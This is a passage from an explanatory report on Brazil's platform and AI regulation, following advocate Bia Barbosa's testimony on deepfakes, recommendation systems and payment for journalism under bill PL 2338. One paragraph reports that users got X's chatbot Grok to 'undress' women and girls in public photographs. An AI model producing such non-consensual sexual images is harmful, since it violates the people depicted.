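- For especially serious content, such as terrorism, incitement to suicide and sexual crimes against children, a platform is liable for a systemic failure to prevent or remove it.

Email, private messaging and closed video meetings also stay under the court-order rule. The court required platforms to set up complaint systems and publish annual transparency reports.

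The ruling ended Article 19's role as the general rule, which Barbosa and her fellow candidates had promised in their manifesto to defend, but it gave platforms some of the transparency duties they had wanted from PL 2630. It also made the companies' argument about incentives more relevant, because a complaint alone can now create a legal risk, giving a cautious platform more reason to remove a lawful post than it had under the Marco Civil.

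The court could not create a regulator to check whether platforms follow these rules. Later in 2025, Congress passed a law to protect children online, but it still had not passed a general one. On 17 September 2026, CGI.br published 46 guidelines for regulating social networks, according to Brasil de Fato's *Comitê Gestor da Internet publica diretriz para regular redes sociais* (2026). In December, the committee renewed its call for "general and robust" regulation, according to Jeronymo's *Comitê Gestor da Internet no Brasil* (2026).

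*Comitê Gestor da Internet no Brasil* (2026), NovoEste's longer version of the story, includes Mielli's explanation that without procedures and a regulator, it was much harder to ensure that companies followed existing rules. The committee also wanted an investigation into whether platforms had treated candidates unequally in the 2026 elections. CGI.br can recommend a regulator, but only Congress can give one the power to investigate and punish.

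## Reporters Without Borders and Brazil's AI bill

Barbosa joined RSF in 2021. Two strands of her advocacy there, the safety of journalists and payment for news, have led her to AI.

Barbosa joined a working group on deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video that pass for real), which the federal government's communication secretariat, the Secretaria de Comunicação Social, created in May 2025. The group's report, *Relatório Grupo de Trabalho Deepfakes*, describes people using generative AI to attack women candidates and journalists, which can frighten them out of public life. The report doesn't necessarily reflect each member's opinions, so Barbosa's testimony to Congress is a better guide to hers.

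The argument about payment began with search engines and social networks, which attract users with news that other companies paid to produce. AI has made it more urgent, because a search engine can now summarise an article and keep the reader on its own site. RSF belongs to the Frente IA Responsável ("Responsible AI Front"), in which journalism groups campaign for payment and transparency alongside screenwriters, dubbing artists and actors. RSF also ran its own campaign for an AI law, with a short video, a projection on the National Library in Brasília and caps reading "AI regulation now". In an August 2025 interview with Brasil de Fato, *‘Regulating big techs means safeguarding Brazilians’ right to be informed’, expert says*, Barbosa presented platform regulation as a guarantee that Brazilians would be well informed.

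### Her case to the Chamber

The Chamber sent PL 2338 to a special committee, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. On 10 September 2025 the committee held a hearing on generative AI, copyright and information integrity. The transcript, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), records Barbosa's testimony and her reply to the rapporteur.

She began by saying that AI lets far more people produce convincing false material and tailor it to different audiences. Once people know this, she argued, they begin to doubt genuine reporting too, so the harm extends well beyond those who believe a particular fake.

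Her Brazilian examples included the disinformation campaign during the floods in Rio Grande do Sul and a series of deepfakes that showed William Bonner, then the anchor of Globo's main evening news, endorsing council candidates in the last local elections. She said hundreds of false videos of a deputy meeting the Pope might do little harm, but a single one about the Supreme Court's president packing his bags to flee the country could be dangerous.

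These cases show that fakes circulate, but not how much they reduce trust in journalism. Barbosa said that manipulated videos had affected voting in Argentina, but gave no evidence. The working group plausibly argues that politicians can dismiss real scandals as deepfakes, but it doesn't measure the effect on trust either.

Her other concern was how news is distributed. Recommendation systems choose which news each person sees, and the companies behind them profit from keeping people engaged, whether or not the information is reliable. Barbosa said that five billion people a day get information through Google and Meta, and that highly personalised feeds expose them to fewer sources. She mentioned research linking this business model to the spread of disinformation but named no studies. She had made the same broader point, about private control over what reaches the public, when discussing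 television at Intervozes.

### Information integrity

Barbosa then made five requests. One was to leave article 2 unchanged. The article lists the bill's principles, including information integrity, which it defines as protecting and promoting "the reliability, precision and consistency of information" to strengthen free expression and other rights. She admitted that the request might seem unnecessary, but said the bill was under enormous pressure.

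João Brant, her former co-author and by then the government's secretary for digital policies, explained information integrity to the committee. The term means an environment in which everyone has access to accurate, reliable information, so that they can take part in public life and make informed decisions. In *PL 2338/2023 Desafios para a integridade da informação*, he traces the concept's recent history to a UN policy brief and a declaration by 35 countries in 2023. The G20 and the OECD adopted it the following year.

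The obvious objection is that someone has to decide what counts as reliable. Article 2 creates no penalty, but judges and regulators could use it when reading the rest of the law, and a hostile government might interpret it broadly. Brant's answer was to keep disinformation out of the bill, as the Senate had done. He wanted the bill to deal with deepfakes that were already criminal, such as those used in fraud, and thought a debate about disinformation would only polarise the committee.

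Barbosa's position is harder to defend on this point. She spent much of her testimony on disinformation and wanted reliable sources to be more visible online, but she didn't say who would choose them. That raises the problem much more directly than keeping a principle in article 2 does.

### Stopping deepfakes at the source

Article 13 bans uses of AI that carry "excessive risk". On deepfakes, the Senate's version covers only systems whose purpose is to make or spread material showing the sexual abuse of children. In her slides from the hearing, *IA e Jornalismo*, Barbosa called for a ban on generating "harmful and non-consensual" deepfakes, penalties for people who deliberately publish them, and a requirement that providers build strong barriers into their systems. She also wanted machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, but warned that a deepfake can hurt someone even when everyone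 knows it is fake.

Ribeiro objected that AI doesn't invent anything by itself, and said that a person with a taxpayer number always gives the command. Barbosa replied that users should be responsible, but so should developers, because they can stop a system from producing sexual deepfakes of children.

That answers Ribeiro, but it is the easiest case because such images are never lawful. Political images are much harder. Barbosa herself said that a fake of Donald Trump dancing with Elon Musk would harm neither man. A provider would have to tell that kind of joke from a smear when the user asks for the image, often without knowing where the user will publish it. If the law punishes only the harmful images that get through, the provider may refuse to depict politicians at all, even in satire.

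The working group faced a similar problem with sexual images of adults, and decided against a ban because the film industry and sex workers have lawful uses for the technology. The Secretaria de Comunicação Social instead proposed that developers get consent from the person shown and identify the user. A service that could not verify consent would have to block the image. The secretariat also wanted to ban any system that makes sexual content involving children possible, whatever the system's purpose. It drafted an exception to its consent-labelling rule for satire of public figures.

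Its report also found a gap in the Senate's labelling rule. Article 19 requires identifiers on synthetic content but is one of the duties for high-risk systems, and the bill doesn't treat general-purpose image generators as high-risk. The rule therefore wouldn't cover most of the tools people use to make deepfakes.

In late 2025 and early 2026, a few months after the hearing, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "undress" women and girls in public photographs, and the practice went viral. This strengthened Barbosa's case for acting on the generator, because punishing individual users could not have prevented those images.

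### The dispute over recommendation systems

Barbosa also wanted article 14 to classify large-scale content recommendation as high-risk, as the Senate rapporteur's earlier text had done. She wanted deputies to delete article 77 as well. Under that article, rules on online content that may affect free expression, including rules on using AI to moderate and recommend posts, can come "only" through specific legislation.

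A video app that selects clips for millions of people during an election shows what is at stake. If its recommendation system were high-risk, the company would have to:

- document and test the system, and keep records of how it operates
- look for discriminatory bias and reduce it
- assess the system's effects on people's rights
- give people affected by it ways to obtain an explanation, contest a result and ask for human review

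If an assessment found that the system was recommending fake endorsements to voters, the company would have to deal with that risk. It would not have to remove every false video, and it could keep recommending clips. Barbosa stressed in her reply to Ribeiro that high-risk systems may operate, but with stronger safeguards.

Under the Senate's text, the company would not have those duties. Article 5 still gives people rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination whatever a system's level of risk, but the company could argue that article 77 stops even these rights from applying to its recommendations. Article 77 would also make it hard for regulators to add recommendation systems to the high-risk list later. Deleting it would remove that obstacle but would not put the systems on the list, so Barbosa needed both changes.

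The wording she wanted to restore also has a gap. It covers automated systems that produce, recommend or distribute content on a large scale "with the aim of maximising" people's time and engagement. A company could argue that its system falls outside this definition because its aim is relevance. A chatbot that answers questions about the news might fall outside it too, although Barbosa told deputies that systems providing access to news should be classified as high-risk.

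The Senate removed content recommendation from the high-risk list as part of the deal that passed the bill in December 2024. There is a good free-expression argument for that decision, because deciding which lawful posts reach an audience is close to deciding who gets heard. As with PL 2630, companies might be overly cautious, this time by showing controversial posts to fewer people. Opponents of PL 2630 also had reason to object if its subject returned in a technical bill about AI. Article 77 at least requires Congress to debate such rules openly.

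Article 77 is weak because the separate law may never come. Congress abandoned PL 2630, and the nearest recent measure is a competition bill. Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, reports that the Chamber passed this bill to increase competition and stop large platforms from favouring their own products. The bill, now in the Senate, doesn't replace the safeguards Barbosa wanted for recommendation.

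### Did the platforms cause the deletion?

Barbosa told the committee that recommendation was removed from the bill and article 77 was added because of heavy pressure from platforms at the end of the Senate debate. In her slides, she calls the article the "Big Techs Amendment".

The companies clearly benefited, and the timing fits her account. She also recommended a nine-month investigation into technology companies' efforts to stop regulation, which Agência Pública and the Latin American Center for Investigative Journalism had published the day before. RSF had supported this work while campaigning for the bill, so the investigation isn't independent of her side, though that doesn't make it wrong.

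But lobbying may not be what changed the votes. Politicians who had fought PL 2630 as censorship already had a reason to oppose these provisions. Even Pedro Uczai, a Workers' Party deputy who shared many of Barbosa's concerns, told the hearing that regulating social networks was difficult and that deputies should deal with AI "for now". Platform pressure probably helped get the provisions removed, but neither Barbosa's testimony nor the slides show that senators would have kept them without it.

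### Payment for journalism

Barbosa's last request was for the bill's copyright section to ensure that journalists and publishers know when AI systems use their work, can decide whether to allow it, and receive compensation. The Senate's version already covered much of this. Article 62 requires developers to disclose the protected content they use, article 64 deals with prohibiting its use, and article 65 requires payment to rights holders for mining, training or development.

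Barbosa left most of the argument to other witnesses. Antônio Paulo Santos of the journalists' federation Fenaj said that Brazilian journalism had lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023, a fall of 18%. Carla Egydio of the digital journalism association Ajor cited research suggesting that about 40% of people read the summary in their search results without clicking on anything. Most of the job losses predate generative AI, so they show how weak the industry already was but are little evidence of AI's effect on it. The search figure is more relevant, because a summary can replace a visit to the newspaper that did the reporting.

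Sérgio Branco, a director of the technology institute ITS-Rio, made the best case against broad mandatory payment. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, the law of the country where an author claims protection applies. If training in Brazil becomes too expensive, companies can train their AI systems in a country that doesn't require payment and sell them to Brazilians. Brazilian authors would get nothing, and local developers would find it harder to compete.

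Branco wanted fewer restrictions on AI training, with payment where owners had opted out or where the material needed a licence, such as articles behind a paywall. Brant replied that companies could move abroad to avoid an opt-out rule too. He added that rights holders in the European Union had found opting out ineffective because they had so little power against AI companies. In Brazil, he said, OpenAI had stopped answering *Folha de S.Paulo*'s emails about a deal but kept collecting its articles, and the newspaper had sued. Branco accepted that the relocation problem was not simple but still thought innovation required flexibility in training.

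Dora Kaufman, a Brazilian academic who writes about AI, questions the basis for payment, arguing that training does not infringe copyright. On this view, a developer extracts information from a work without reproducing it in the way copyright law forbids. Branco said that the committee had heard both accounts of what training does and that he could not settle the technical question. Victor Drummond, who represents actors, pointed out that Brazilian copyright law also covers uses "that may be invented". This provision supports the case for payment only if training uses the work itself rather than just data taken from it.

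Two practical problems would remain even if Barbosa won the legal argument. Under Article 65, payment goes to rights holders, who are often publishers, so a reporter might receive nothing. Copyright also doesn't protect facts, so an AI system can rewrite a news story without copying its expression. Branco suggested that competition law might therefore suit journalism better.

Diogo Cortiz, an AI researcher at PUC-SP, explained the other problem: a developer can list the material it collects for training but can't list in advance what a chatbot will find when it searches the web for an answer. He suggested ProRata, which estimates how much each source contributed to an answer, as a possible basis for payment. Barbosa's slides cover both training and use, but she didn't say how to divide the money for either. Egydio wanted collective bargaining so that small outlets would not have to negotiate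 alone.

### Where the bill stands

In June 2026, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out an immediate vote on the AI bill. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* reported that Ribeiro was still drafting his opinion. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that progress depended on talks with senators. By July, the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

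The bill was still with the special committee in August. That month Congress's Social Communication Council, on which Barbosa once sat, debated whether AI companies should pay journalists and other content producers, as Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026) reported. On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

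The Senate's text therefore remains the starting point. It contains the information integrity and copyright provisions Barbosa wanted to keep. It still includes article 77 and lacks her broader deepfake ban and the high-risk label for recommendation systems. The government's deepfake proposals would meet part of her second request if Ribeiro adopted them. Barbosa does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill in 2026, or ever on AI risks beyond information, such as loss of human control.

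Ribeiro revealed little of his position at the hearing. He said that he favoured regulation, wanted similar rules for connected technologies and didn't know how to deal with search engines. Prado (2026) reports in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* that he visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip and argued for looser AI rules. Humberto Ribeiro, a director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, has since accused the deputy of hollowing out AI regulation. The visits alone don't prove that, and how he treats articles 14 and 77 in his opinion will be better evidence.
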